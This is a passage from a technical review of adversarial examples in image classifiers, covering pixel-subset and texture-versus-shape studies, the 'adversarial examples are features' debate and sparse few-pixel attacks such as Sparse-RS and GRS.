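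The chosen subsets also transferred poorly to other networks trained on whole images. One ResNet18 classified its own subsets with 94.8% accuracy, but a second ResNet18, which differed only in its random starting weights, classified them with 25.8% accuracy. Carter and colleagues infer that many different rules work equally well on CIFAR-10.

To check that the subsets didn't just reflect a quirk of one network, Carter and colleagues trained new networks on them from scratch. These networks did almost as well on chosen subsets of unseen images as ordinary networks do on whole images (fourth row). The researchers take this as proof that the subsets contain real statistical signals that generalise.

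Another explanation is that the choice of pixels reveals the label. Suppose the first network tends to keep pixels near the top of airplane pictures and near the middle of frog pictures. A new network could then learn the labels from the positions alone, even if all the visible pixels had the same colour. Carter and colleagues partly guarded against this by choosing pixels according to the first network's predicted label, so the choice did not reveal the true label when the prediction was wrong. But it could still reveal the prediction, which was right about 95% of the time.

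Their tests across network designs strongly suggest such a leak. ResNet20, a smaller network, scored 92.5% when trained and tested on whole images, but 94.9% with only the 5% of pixels that ResNet18 had chosen. ResNet18 fell from 95.2% on whole images to 92.5% on the pixels that ResNet20 had chosen. In both cases, the accuracy was close to what the network that chose the pixels had scored on whole images. A network should not do better with a twentieth of the pixels than with all of them unless the selection adds information. The retraining test therefore does not establish how much the pixel values alone predict.

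Random subsets avoid this problem because no network selects them. Networks trained on a random 5% of each image reached 50% to 54% accuracy on random subsets of unseen images, about five times the rate expected from guessing. The 51 scattered pixels in each subset can show that a scene is mostly blue or green, but are too few to show a feature such as an ear in any detail. Surface statistics alone therefore predict CIFAR-10 labels fairly well, though the test does not establish how much a network trained on whole images uses them.

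On ImageNet, Carter and colleagues used gradients to remove pixels in batches of 100. Inception v3 needed an average of only 9% of an image's pixels to stay at least 90% confident. Many of the remaining pixels lay outside the object, on the plate and table around a pizza, the bamboo near a panda or the sky behind a traffic light. But which pixels remain depends on the removal method. On CIFAR-10, the gradient method kept pixels at the edges of images much more often than masking one pixel at a time did. Several subsets of an image's pixels can each be enough for a confident classification, so finding one in the background does not rule out another on the object.

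Carter and colleagues themselves call the subsets valid statistical patterns of the benchmark, and this is the main reply to claims that networks cheat by using surface statistics. A pattern that predicts the labels of unseen images is real evidence within that dataset, and ordinary training rewards only correct label prediction. If blue pixels make "airplane" or "ship" more likely, a network is correct to use them. The dataset is then at least as much at fault as the network, because colour predicts the labels so well.

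This reply applies to the random subsets and the fine detail in Jo and Bengio's experiment. It does not apply to static or sparse fooling images, because no collection of test photographs shows that static is good evidence of a lion. A statistic that is valid in one dataset can also fail elsewhere. Carter and colleagues mention a skin-cancer classifier that relied on rulers, which dermatologists included in photographs when they already suspected cancer. The classifier did well on its test images, but a ruler would not indicate cancer in a clinic that photographs every mole with one.

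The training procedure also has some influence, even with the same photographs. Carter and colleagues hid a random 20% of the pixels during both training and testing. ResNet18's accuracy fell by one percentage point on ordinary images but rose from 75.1% to 80.4% on damaged versions of them. The network also needed more pixels to reach a confident answer, which suggests that it relied on evidence spread more widely across the image.

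### Texture against shape

Texture, such as fur or bark, has traits of both a surface statistic and a recognisable feature. It resembles a surface statistic because a network can detect it from small patches without detecting the object's outline. But people can also name it as a property of the object, such as an elephant's wrinkled skin.

*ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture* (Geirhos and Michaelis, 2018) tested whether networks classify images by texture or by shape. The tests used style transfer, a method that repaints one image with the textures of another, to make pictures such as a cat with elephant skin. A standard ResNet-50 labelled that picture "Indian elephant" with a probability of 63.9%, and no kind of cat was among its top three answers. Across such images, networks trained on ImageNet mostly followed the texture, while people mostly followed the shape. The same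 ResNet-50 design learned to rely on shape when trained on a repainted version of ImageNet. The preference for texture was therefore not built into the design, which supports the reply that the dataset is partly responsible.

Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, raised three objections to the method. The repainted textures carried colours and fragments of shape from the second object. They also filled the background, which gave the network more texture than shape to use. Participants answered by clicking on silhouettes of the categories, which may have drawn their attention to shape. More generally, the cue that wins a conflict need not be the one a network depends on in normal pictures.

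Burgert and colleagues therefore weakened one cue at a time and measured how much accuracy remained. They disrupted shape by cutting each image into a grid and shuffling the pieces, reduced texture with a filter that smooths surfaces but largely keeps edges, and removed colour by converting images to grey. Twenty people saw each image for a fifth of a second and chose from 16 written category names. The table gives accuracy on the altered images as a share of accuracy on the originals.

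| | 3-by-3 shuffle | 6-by-6 shuffle | Smoothed texture | No colour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 96.5% | 76.3% | 97.9% | 99.9% |
| ResNet-50, basic training | 83.2% | 27.6% | 79.5% | 92.4% |
| ResNet-50, modern training | 94.3% | 61.8% | 86.7% | 94.8% |
| EfficientNet | 87.0% | 24.0% | 89.2% | 98.7% |
| CLIP | 95.9% | 75.8% | 94.9% | 98.4% |

Shuffling the pieces of an image keeps the texture inside each piece, so a network that relied only on texture should have lost little accuracy. ResNet-50 with basic training lost nearly three quarters of its accuracy on the 6-by-6 shuffle. Burgert and colleagues conclude that such networks depend mainly on local shape, meaning the contours of parts such as an eye or a wheel. Modern training reduced this dependence in ResNet-50, but EfficientNet, a later convolutional design, still had it. The results for CLIP, which was trained to match pictures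 with captions, were closest to those for people.

The comparison between shape and texture is uneven, however. By the researchers' measures, the 6-by-6 shuffle left about 18% of the edge structure, while smoothing left 52% of the fine texture, so part of the larger loss from shuffling could be due to the stronger treatment. Burgert and colleagues acknowledge that shuffling also adds straight edges between the pieces, which could mislead a network. They chose most of the pictures from those that a ResNet-50 had classified most confidently, so the test contained few hard cases.

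Texture mattered more when the network had to make finer distinctions. With all 1,000 ImageNet classes, ResNet-50 retained an average of 62% of its accuracy after smoothing and 24% after the 6-by-6 shuffle. The greater loss from smoothing on finer distinctions would make sense if telling dog breeds apart often depends on their coats.

These results contradict the claim that convolutional networks are inherently biased towards texture. The repainted-ImageNet experiment had already provided evidence against the bias being inherent. The narrower finding that texture can override shape when the two conflict still holds for the images that Geirhos and Michaelis used. Both experiments also suggest that standard ImageNet networks depend more than people do on small-scale detail and less on how the parts fit together. This is a weaker claim than that networks match pixel statistics, because some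 of that detail consists of recognisable parts.

The training images also change which cues matter. When Burgert and colleagues trained the same ResNet-50 design on aerial photographs, smoothing the texture harmed it far more than it harmed networks trained on everyday photographs. Removing colour caused a large loss in performance on most of the medical datasets. Fields and housing estates differ in texture more than in outline, and stained blood cells differ in colour. In these cases, a network that relies on texture or colour is using much the same evidence as a human expert.

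## Whether adversarial changes carry features of the wrong class (from 2019)

If a network relies on faint patterns that predict labels in ordinary photographs, an attacker can change a label by altering those patterns. An altered photograph of a cat would then contain real evidence for "dog" that people cannot see. Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, tested this by training new networks on altered images with the wrong labels, such as altered cats labelled "dog". The new networks classified ordinary photographs far better than chance. The changes were spread over the whole image, but the evidence is weaker for changes to a few pixels.

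### Useful features that a small change can reverse

Ilyas and colleagues define a feature as any function f that turns an image x into a number, scaled to have an average of 0 and a variance of 1. For two classes with labels y = +1 and y = −1, a feature is ρ-useful if

E[y · f(x)] ≥ ρ

where E is the average over images and ρ is positive. The product is positive whenever the feature's sign matches the label. A useful feature is also γ-robustly useful, for a positive γ, if it still matches the label on average after the most damaging change δ that the attacker may make:

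E[min over δ of y · f(x + δ)] ≥ γ.

A useful, non-robust feature meets the first condition but fails the second, even with γ = 0. Suppose a feature's usefulness is 0.8. If an attacker can lower y · f(x) by 0.3 on every image, the average is still 0.5 and the feature is robust. If the attacker can lower it by 1.2, the average falls to −0.4 and the feature is now correlated with the wrong class.

A feature can be robust to one kind of attack and not to another. A faint pattern spread over the whole image may reverse under tiny changes across the image but barely respond to one changed pixel. A feature that measures the sharpest isolated speck behaves the opposite way. Results about tiny, widespread changes therefore do not automatically apply to random-pixel attacks.

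Ordinary training favours features that help classification, whether or not they are robust. Ilyas and colleagues analysed the case where the data in each class are normally distributed. To illustrate their argument, suppose one measurement averages +1 in one class and −1 in the other, with a standard deviation of 1. A second averages +0.01 and −0.01, with a standard deviation of 0.005. If the two vary independently, the best classifier weights each by its average divided by its variance, which gives the score x₁ + 400x₂. This classifier is right 98.7% of the time, compared with 84.1% using the first measurement alone.

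A typical member of the positive class scores 1 + 4 = 5. Lowering the second measurement by only 0.02 reduces the score by 8 and flips the label. No other rule would be more accurate on unaltered data, but this one is fragile because its most informative measurement differs very little between the classes.

Li and Li (2024), in *Adversarial Training Can Provably Improve Robustness*, studied training on a particular structured model of data. They proved that standard training mainly learns the non-robust feature, while adversarial training strengthens the robust feature and suppresses the non-robust one.

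### Training on images with the wrong labels

The central experiment of Ilyas and colleagues has five steps:

1. Train a ResNet-50 on CIFAR-10 in the ordinary way.
2. Choose a new class for each training image, either at random or by always taking the next class in the list.
3. Use the network's gradients to alter the image until the network assigns it to the new class.
4. Replace the image's label with the new class.
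5. Train a new network from scratch on these images and labels, then test it on unaltered photographs with their correct labels.

The length of each change was at most 0.5, with pixel values scaled from 0 to 1. A change of that length, spread evenly over a CIFAR-10 image, moves each value by about 2.3 steps out of 255. A picture of a cat labelled "dog" therefore still looks like a cat, and to a person the new training set seems full of wrong labels. The researchers repeated the experiment on Restricted ImageNet, which sorts some of ImageNet's animal photographs into nine groups. The table gives accuracy on unaltered test images.

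| Training images | CIFAR-10 | Restricted ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Altered, random labels | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Altered, next-class labels | 43.7% | 64.4% |

With random labels, the visible object is unrelated to the label, so the new network can learn the labels only from the alterations or by memorising them. If the alterations exploited only quirks of the first network, the new network would learn a rule that is useless on real photographs. Its accuracy was 63.3% on CIFAR-10, where guessing would give 10%, which suggests that the alterations contain patterns that also occur in real members of the new class.

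The next-class labels make a harder test because they consistently pair each kind of object with the wrong label. If every cat is labelled "dog", a network that learns to recognise cats by their ears will label real cats as dogs. On CIFAR-10, the new network gave 43.7% of the ordinary test images their correct label and 16.2% the next label in the list, so it had learned more from the alterations than from the objects.

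As a control, Ilyas and colleagues altered the images with an adversarially trained network, which should depend less on non-robust features. After training on these images with next-class labels, the new network gave the correct label to only 5.8% of test images and the next label to 65.5%, because it had learned to associate the visible objects with the wrong labels.

*Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (Crawford, Khanna and colleagues, 2026) repeated the CIFAR-10 experiment and got similar accuracies of 62.0% with random labels and 33.4% with next-class labels. The basic finding therefore holds, although the second figure is 10 points lower than the original.

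The same idea could explain why adversarial examples carry over between networks, because two networks trained on similar photographs learn some of the same fragile features. Ilyas and colleagues trained five network designs on the altered images with next-class labels. The designs that learned the most from these images also tended to be fooled most often by the first network's adversarial examples.

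They also tried to remove the non-robust features from the training set. For each training image, they took an unrelated photograph and adjusted it until an adversarially trained network's last internal layer responded to it as it did to the training image. A network trained normally on the adjusted photographs reached 85.4% accuracy on unaltered photographs. Under attacks of length 0.25, it classified 48.2% of test images correctly, compared with 4.5% for a network trained the same way on the original images.

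That protection does not hold against stronger attacks. In the replication by Crawford and colleagues, accuracy fell to 2.0% when the attack could change each pixel value by up to 8 out of 255, while a network that was itself adversarially trained kept 61.6%. They found that the network trained on the filtered images was using non-robust features again. A network can build a robust feature out of many non-robust ones, so filtering the images does not determine which features the next network will learn.

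### Errors that carry no such information

The online journal *Distill* published comments on the experiment in August 2019, and the original researchers replied in *Discussion and Author Responses* (Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues, 2019). In the most important comment, Preetum Nakkiran constructed adversarial examples from which a new network could learn nothing useful.

Nakkiran's method attacks one network while keeping a group of similar networks on the right answer. As Crawford and colleagues write it, the attack lowers the sum

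L(f₀(x), t) + L(f̃(x), y)

where L is a penalty that grows as a network's answer departs from the given label, f₀ is the network under attack, t is the wrong class, f̃ is the average output of the other networks and y is the original class. The first term pushes the attacked network towards the wrong class. The second penalises changes that the other networks would also treat as evidence against the right class.

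When Crawford and colleagues repeated the relabelling experiment with these images, accuracy on ordinary photographs was 11.3% with random labels and 7.8% with next-class labels, about what guessing would give. Yet the images had fooled the first network almost every time, so misclassification alone does not show that an image contains features of the wrong class.

Engstrom and colleagues accepted this result, but replied that they had never meant to claim that all adversarial examples come from useful features, only that many do and that fixing "bugs" will therefore not remove the problem. This reasonably defends their experiment, but it is a narrower claim than the original paper's title suggests. They also noted that Nakkiran's examples do not transfer between networks and that networks learn nothing useful from them, which fits their finding that transferability and usefulness for training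 go together.

Gabriel Goh raised the subtler problem that alterations can add a little of a robust feature. Suppose a feature is +1 for cats and −1 for dogs, and an attacker can shift it by at most 0.1. If the new labels are random, the feature's average match with them starts at 0 and rises to 0.1 after the attack. A network could learn from that small match even though the feature is robust. If there are only two classes and every label is swapped, the match starts at −1 and rises only to −0.9, so the feature still indicates the original class.

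This weakens the random-label result but not the next-class one. The control with the adversarially trained network may indicate the size of the effect, since its alterations gave 25.2% accuracy with random labels, well above guessing. If leakage caused that, it could also explain some of the 63.3%. The next-class result of 43.7% is therefore safer evidence for non-robust features.

Eric Wallace found that networks can also learn from other kinds of incorrectly labelled data, and suggested that the new network was copying the old one. For example, the most efficient alteration against a linear classifier is a faint copy of the classifier's weights, so a new classifier trained on enough altered images can recover those weights and become as accurate as the first.

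Engstrom and colleagues answered that the new networks could have different designs, which rules out copying weights one by one. They had proposed that the new networks copy the old network's features, which would help on real photographs only if those features were useful. This answers the objection with respect to predictive information, but it does not identify the features, which could include background colours. In their example, a network that associates green backgrounds with frogs might label a horse on grass "frog", and a second network trained on that label could learn the same association.

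### How often the errors involve shared features

Since both kinds of adversarial example exist, Crawford and colleagues estimated how common each is. They attacked one ResNet-50, then showed the original and altered images to four networks that differed only in their random starting weights. If the four networks' average output changed about as much as it does between real photographs of the two classes, they concluded that the attack had altered features of the data. If it hardly changed, they called the alteration a bug of the attacked network.

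The table gives the share of successful alterations on CIFAR-10 that moved the other networks by less than a tenth of the normal distance between the two classes. The last column is for sharpness-aware training, a method for finding weights that still work well when changed slightly.

| Largest change per value | Ordinary training | Sharpness-aware training |
|---|---|---|
| 1 step out of 255 | 64.3% | 27.8% |
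| 3 steps | 39.6% | 16.2% |
| 5 steps | 14.5% | 3.8% |
| 8 steps | 0.2% | 0.2% |

Most of the errors from the weakest attack were therefore specific to one network, while nearly all those from the strongest attack involved patterns that the other networks also used. Sharpness-aware training reduced the bugs but did not make the shared features harder to alter. The average length of change needed was 0.38 with or without it, compared with 1.61 after adversarial training. The two weaknesses respond to different treatments, which is some evidence that they are different.

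The measure depends on the assumption that separately trained networks share their useful features. An attack that exploits a real pattern only one network has learned will look like a bug, while one that exploits a defect common to all five will look like a feature. Crawford and colleagues also expect the two kinds to form a continuous range, so the cut-off at a tenth is a convenience.

In a second test, which needs no other networks, Crawford and colleagues applied to the adversarial examples the same random flips, shifts, small rotations and colour changes they had used in training. Ordinary adversarial examples kept their wrong label 95.1% of the time, about as often as one would expect a real photograph to keep its label. Examples of Nakkiran's kind returned to the original label 85.7% of the time.

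Researchers could run both tests on few-pixel attacks. If a successful pixel change stopped working when the whole picture, including the changed pixel, moved by one column, it would probably be a bug. We cannot predict the outcome from the results for haze-like changes, because a one-pixel change affects very little of the picture but can be large in Euclidean length. The successful one-pixel changes of Su and colleagues averaged about half the full range in each colour, which gives a length of about 0.9. That is nearly twice the limit in the relabelling experiment, although 1,023 of the 1,024 pixels stayed the same.

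### Patterns that help only with labels

In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2023) set a stricter standard, under which a real feature should help with several kinds of learning, not just learning from labels. They point out that an attacker can plant a meaningless mark on all the training images of one class. The mark then predicts the label perfectly but has nothing to do with the object.

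They made two versions of CIFAR-10 by the matching method of Ilyas and colleagues, one with an adversarially trained network and one with an ordinary network. They then trained networks on each version, once with labels and once with each of three methods that don't use labels: contrastive learning, which matches different views of the same picture; masked modelling, which fills in hidden patches; and diffusion, which removes added noise. Finally, they trained a linear classifier on each network's internal activity and compared its accuracy on real photographs with the accuracy the same method achieved when trained on ordinary images.

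For the robust version, all four methods kept at least 79.1% of their usual accuracy. For the non-robust version, the worst kept only 30.7%, and contrastive learning kept 43.3%. Adversarial examples also transferred well between three supervised network designs but poorly between kinds of learning, even when both used a ResNet-50. Li and colleagues conclude that non-robust features are shortcuts specific to one kind of learning.

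The results suggest that these features are useful only in some settings, but the comparison puts them at a disadvantage. In the non-robust images, the pattern for the assigned class is faint and lies on top of a visible object from an unrelated picture. A method that learns without labels is likely to represent the visible object and lose the faint pattern. In the robust images, the visible content matches the label. The low scores could therefore be partly due to how faint the patterns are, rather than to their absence from real members of the class.

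Both findings can be true, because a pattern can predict the labels of new photographs even if a good description of the picture could leave it out.

### Learning from a few changed pixels

The most direct evidence on few-pixel changes comes from *Theoretical Understanding of Learning from Adversarial Perturbations* (Kumano, Kera and Yamasaki, 2024). The same researchers had earlier made the sparse fooling images, which networks label confidently from a few pixels on a plain background. In the 2024 paper, they asked whether a network can learn a class from changes to a few pixels.

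Their theory covers a network with one hidden layer and two classes. Only the hidden layer learns, training continues indefinitely in infinitely small steps, and the training images must be nearly orthogonal. Two images are orthogonal if multiplying their matching values and adding up the results gives zero. Under these conditions, earlier work had proved that the network's decision on an image z depends only on the sign of v·z, where

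v = λ₁y₁x₁ + λ₂y₂x₂ + … + λ_N y_N x_N.

Here x₁ to x_N are the training images, y₁ to y_N are their labels (+1 or −1), and the λ are positive weights. So v is a weighted sum of one class's images minus a weighted sum of the other class's images.

The most efficient attack on this boundary moves an image along v. If the attacker may change only k values, it picks the k positions where v is largest in size and adds

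η = ε · t · v_M / ‖v_M‖

where t is the target class (+1 or −1), ε is the length of the change, and v_M is v with every other position set to zero. Even a sparse change is therefore a fragment of the training images, which is the sense in which Kumano and colleagues say that it contains class features.

A new network trained on the altered images is shaped by both the wrongly labelled pictures and a partial copy of the old network's boundary. When the labels are random, the effects of the pictures mostly cancel out as the number of images grows, while the copies of the boundary all point the same way and add up. The new network then agrees with the old one on most test images, except for some that closely resemble particular training images.

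The assumptions are far from real image classification. The orthogonality condition becomes stricter as the number of images grows, and it can hold only if there are no more images than values per image. CIFAR-10 does not meet this requirement, since it has 50,000 training images with 3,072 values each. The result for sparse changes also requires k to remain a fixed share of the image as images get larger, so it does not cover changes to a single pixel in that case. And because v is made from whole images, the theory does not separate recognisable features from fragile ones, a distinction that Kumano and colleagues explicitly leave aside.

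In an experiment on artificial two-class data, adversarial changes carried less information about the class when they altered fewer values. Kumano and colleagues added sparse adversarial changes to random noise, trained a new network on the results and tested it on the original data. Accuracy was 93% when the changes covered 5% of the values, 64% at 0.1% and 51% at 0.01%, close to the 50% expected from guessing.

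They also ran the experiment on real images. At each step, the attack added the pixel with the largest gradient to the set it could change, then adjusted all the pixels in that set, with no limit on how much each could change. The table gives the new networks' accuracy on ordinary test images. Fashion-MNIST is a set of small greyscale pictures of clothing, and all three datasets have ten classes.

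| Images | Pixels the attack could change | Random wrong labels | Next-class labels | Changes added to noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 10 of 784 | 28.4% | 0.7% | 33.2% |
| Fashion-MNIST | 35 of 784 | 10.5% | 1.3% | 26.2% |
| CIFAR-10 | 150 of 1,024 | 54.9% | 16.8% | 9.9% |

The 54.9% accuracy for CIFAR-10 is the best evidence that sparse changes can carry information about a class. But the attack could change about 15% of the pixels, far more than most few-pixel attacks. When the visible object competed with the changes, accuracy fell to 16.8%, compared with 42.8% for changes spread over the whole image.

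On MNIST and Fashion-MNIST, the next-class results are far below chance. The new networks evidently learned to recognise the visible digits and clothes but with the wrong labels, so the changed pixels were much weaker evidence than the objects. Any information in the MNIST changes may also be recognisable to people. In the early few-pixel attack by Papernot and colleagues, the pixels chosen on a blank image sometimes formed a legible digit, and changing ten pixels could similarly add part of a stroke.

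### A pixel found by chance

The pixels in that experiment came from a gradient toward a particular class. A random-pixel attack uses no gradient, so any class information in its pixels has to come from keeping only the draws that succeed.

If a share p of all draws succeeds on an image, learning that a draw succeeded provides log₂(1/p) bits about which change it was, and selection can add no more information than that. This is one bit if half the draws succeed and about ten bits if one in a thousand does. A critical pixel is therefore nearly arbitrary if the image has a tiny margin, but much more specific if the margin is wide and critical pixels are rare.

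Even those ten bits describe the attacked network and may not describe the class. Some of the rare pixels that work may imitate part of a real pattern, such as the bright glint in a dog's eye. Others may activate a window of weights that happens to raise the "dog" score only in that network. A search that accepts any success will find both kinds. An attack aimed at one class across thousands of images is more likely to find what those images have in common, because the gradient mostly reflects patterns that training reinforced repeatedly.

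Relabelling could separate these possibilities, but only with a control. When one pixel changes a cat's label, the new label is often "dog", and the network may already have scored the picture as somewhat dog-like. A new network trained with that label could then learn about dogs from the rest of the picture, much as in Wallace's experiments. The control would use the same pictures and the same wrong labels, but with random pixel changes that had failed to change the original network's answer. Only the accuracy gained over this control would measure the information in the changed pixels.

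### Interference between stored features

Another explanation is that the changes exploit the way networks store features. *Toy Models of Superposition* describes how a network can represent more features than it has dimensions by giving them slightly overlapping directions. This works because most features are absent from most images, so overlapping features are rarely active together, but an attacker can activate many of them at once.

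Suppose the direction for "dog" overlaps by 0.1 with each of 100 unrelated features. Activating one of these features at a strength of 0.1 adds 0.01 to the apparent amount of "dog", which the network can ignore. Activating all 100 at that strength adds 1.0. This is the same accumulation that Goodfellow and colleagues described, but over internal features instead of pixels. The altered image would contain small amounts of many real features but nothing specific to dogs.

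Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, tested the idea on small networks that compress 100 artificial features into 20 units and then reconstruct them. They made the features rarer in the training data, which led the networks to pack in more of them. Vulnerability to small changes generally rose with packing, but dipped where features paired up in opposite directions. Adversarial training reduced the packing, and an ordinary network had about twice as much average interference as an adversarially trained one.

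They could test only one direction of the link in a real network, because there is no way to set how much superposition a real network has. They took versions of ResNet-18 with increasing amounts of adversarial training on ImageNet and trained a sparse autoencoder on each. A sparse autoencoder is a second network trained to rebuild the first one's activity from a small number of features at a time. The reconstructions were more accurate for more robust networks.

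Gorton and Lewis take this as a sign of less superposition and could think of no other explanation. But adversarial training changes a network in many other ways, and activity that varied in fewer ways would also be easier to rebuild. The small networks are good evidence that superposition can make a network vulnerable, but the evidence that it does so in image classifiers is still indirect. *Adversarial Attacks Leverage Interference Between Features in Superposition* (2025) also argues for the link, using artificial models and public datasets.

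Superposition could explain results on both sides of the *Distill* discussion. Networks that pack their features in similar ways would share some interference, so attacks would transfer between them and new networks could learn from those attacks. If the packing differs, an attack would work on only one network, as Nakkiran's examples do. The explanation is less developed for a single pixel, because it relies on many small contributions. One extreme pixel would have to activate many overlapping features at once. This is possible because the pixel falls under many windows of weights, but the experiments on small networks and ResNet-18 did not test it.

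### Human guesses and informative artefacts

*Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction* (Buckner, 2020) describes two experiments which suggest that people may be able to see some of the patterns. Zhou and Firestone showed people nonsense images that had fooled networks and asked which label a computer would probably give. For most of the images, people chose the computer's label at rates well above chance. Elsayed and colleagues altered photographs in ways that could mislead people with limited time to look. For example, people often mistook an altered cat for a dog.

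Zhou and Firestone suggest that networks classify a picture by what it looks like and cannot distinguish that from what it is. A person can see that red stitching on white looks like a baseball without believing it is one. Their result makes it less likely that networks and people use completely different features. But guessing a computer's answer from a list of labels is much easier than naming the object unprompted, and the labels may help people find a resemblance they would otherwise have missed. Neither experiment used photographs with a few changed pixels, which people can see but treat as irrelevant.

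The philosopher Buckner asks what kind of thing a pattern is if it predicts labels but makes no sense to people. It could be a real property of the objects that human vision misses, or an artefact of the way a network processes images. An artefact can still be informative, as when a lens flare in a photograph helps to locate the sun even though no such shape was in the sky.

The difficulty goes back to a puzzle by the philosopher Nelson Goodman. In a simple version, "grue" means green before some future date and blue after it. Every emerald examined so far is both green and grue, so past observations fit "all emeralds are green" and "all emeralds are grue" equally well. Similarly, success on test images from the same collection doesn't show whether a pattern belongs to dogs, to that collection, or to the way networks process it.

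Buckner thinks the relabelling experiment shows that the sensitive features are more than accidents of one training set. That holds for the alterations that new networks learned from, but not for Nakkiran's. Li and colleagues' later findings also fit the idea that the features are artefacts fairly well, because a property of the animals should have been useful to more than one kind of learning. An artefact might be useful to only one kind, much as a lens flare appears in photographs from many cameras but never in a drawing of the same scene.

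## Stronger searches, training against them and present results (2020 to 2026)

Few-pixel errors turned out to be much easier to find than the first experiments suggested. A random search method from 2020 changes the classifier's label for nearly every ImageNet photograph by altering 50 pixels, using only valid colour values. Researchers have since trained networks that resist such attacks far better, though these networks are usually somewhat less accurate on unaltered images. There is little evidence on whether they rely more on recognisable features.

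### A random search that keeps its gains

Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2020), in *Sparse-RS*, described an attack of the same name. It needs the network's scores but no gradients. With a budget of k pixels, it works as follows:

1. Choose k pixels at random and give each a random extreme colour, with red, green and blue each at either 0 or 255.
2. Restore a random few of the changed pixels, and give random extreme colours to the same number of unchanged ones.
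3. Submit the new image. Keep the swap if it lowers the loss, and undo it otherwise.
4. Return to step 2 until the label is wrong or the attack has used 10,000 queries.

The loss is usually the margin, which falls below zero once a wrong class leads. The number of pixels in each swap shrinks over time, from many to just one or two. RandAdv, by contrast, starts over on every try.

With a limit of k = 50 pixels, or 0.1% of a 224-by-224 photograph, Sparse-RS raised the error rate of a 16-layer VGG network to 98.2% and that of a ResNet-50 to 95.8%. These figures include photographs that the networks misclassified without any attack. In 2016, LocSearchAdv had needed more than 200 pixels on average and still failed on about half of the photographs that a 19-layer VGG network classified correctly. The better of two white-box attacks, which had access to the networks' gradients, reached only 87.0%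 on the VGG network and 81.2% on the ResNet-50 with the same 50-pixel limit.

By changing 150 pixels, Sparse-RS made the VGG network misclassify every photograph that it had originally classified correctly, with a median of only 25 queries. A search that started afresh on each draw would need a 2.7% chance of success per draw to match that median. A single random change probably has a lower chance than this, because Sparse-RS builds on earlier changes that helped, and the chance must vary a great deal between photographs.

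*Propose with the Gradient, Accept with the Loss* has a worked example of why keeping gains matters so much. Suppose an image has 1,024 pixels and the attacker may change 20. Fifty of the pixels are helpful, meaning that changing any one of them takes the same amount off the margin, and the label flips once ten of the 20 changed pixels are helpful. A random set of 20 contains about one helpful pixel on average. The chance that it contains at least ten is no more than

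C(20, 10) × (50/1,024)¹⁰ ≈ 184,756 × 7.7 × 10⁻¹⁴ ≈ 1.4 × 10⁻⁸,

where C(20, 10) is the number of ways to choose ten pixels out of 20. That is about one success in 70 million draws. (The formula gives an upper limit. An exact count comes to about one in 250 million.)

Now let the attacker swap one pixel at a time and keep each swap that lowers the margin. If j of the 20 changed pixels are already helpful, a swap improves the set when it removes an unhelpful pixel and adds a helpful one. The probability of that is

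(20 − j)/20 × (50 − j)/1,004,

where 1,004 is the number of unchanged pixels. The first gain takes about 20 steps on average and the tenth about 45. All ten together take about 300.

A classifier would give an image like this the same label after almost any random change to 20 pixels, but a search would find a change that alters the label within a few hundred steps. Sparse-RS can therefore have high success rates even if random changes almost never affect the label.

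In real networks, the effects of pixels don't add up exactly as they do in the example. The same paper found that the effect of a swap almost equalled the effect of removing one pixel plus that of adding the other, with correlations between 0.95 and 1.00. This check covers only two changes at a time, not ten. Useful swaps were also rare in the hardest images, those that had survived almost 1,000 steps. About one random swap in 500 would have lowered the margin of an ordinary CIFAR-10 network, even with well-chosen colours, compared with about one in 20 for an ordinary ImageNet network.

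### Adding gradients to the search

*Sparse-PGD* (Zhong and Liu, 2024) uses gradients, which ought to make the search faster. The attack gives every pixel a score and a provisional colour change. At each step it moves the scores along the gradient, applies the colour changes of the k pixels with the highest scores, and adjusts the colours according to the sign of the gradient. If the selection stays the same for three steps without success, the attack draws new random scores. One version adjusts only the colours of the selected pixels, while the other adjusts colours across the whole image so that a pixel already has a useful colour when it is selected.

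Neither version is stronger on every network, and Sparse-RS beats both on some. Zhong and Liu therefore combined all three in a test called sparse-AutoAttack. It runs each attack for up to 10,000 steps and counts an image as robust only if the network still classifies it correctly after all three attacks.

Sparse PGD accepts every gradient step, whether or not the loss falls. This is risky because a jump to an extreme colour is too large for the gradient to predict its effect well. *Propose with the Gradient, Accept with the Loss* compared the predicted and actual effects of fully changing one more pixel, again in images that had survived almost 1,000 steps. The correlation was 0.10 to 0.28 for nine adversarially trained CIFAR-10 networks, and −0.21 to 0.04 for five ImageNet networks. A saliency map, which ranks pixels by their gradients, is therefore a weak guide to the effect of fully changing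 a pixel, at least in images like these.

Parts of the gradient were more useful. On the nine CIFAR-10 networks, its sign correctly indicated the best of the eight extreme colours for a pixel 26% to 36% of the time, compared with 12.5% by chance. On adversarially trained ImageNet networks, the gradient also indicated fairly well which of the changed pixels contributed least.

The same paper introduces gradient-guided random search (GRS), an attack that uses these parts. Like Sparse-RS, GRS swaps pixels and keeps a swap only if the loss falls. But it draws new pixels with a mild preference for those with high gradient scores, so a pixel scoring one standard deviation above average is 1.28 times as likely to be drawn as an average one. It has a stronger preference for removing the pixels that seem to contribute least. It also sets each new colour by the sign of the gradient and does not propose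 the same pixel again until a swap succeeds.

The acceptance rule mattered most to the attack's success. When GRS accepted every swap, as sparse PGD does, an ordinary ResNet-50 classified 27.3% of ImageNet photographs correctly after a 50-pixel attack, compared with 3.3% when GRS used its normal rule.

The table gives robust accuracy after 10,000 steps of each attack, so a lower figure means a stronger attack. The sparse PGD column uses the better of its two versions. The last two rows are for networks trained with Zhong and Liu's methods to resist changes to a few pixels.

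| Network | Pixels changed | Sparse PGD | Sparse-RS | GRS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ordinary training | 5 | 8.7% | 6.8% | 6.0% |
| CIFAR-10, ordinary training | 10 | 0.2% | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| ImageNet ResNet-50, ordinary training | 20 | 23.9% | 20.0% | 17.2% |
| ImageNet ResNet-50, ordinary training | 50 | 3.7% | 5.3% | 3.3% |
| CIFAR-10, sAT | 20 | 75.0% | 35.2% | 34.8% |
| CIFAR-10, sTRADES | 20 | 80.5% | 61.4% | 58.0% |

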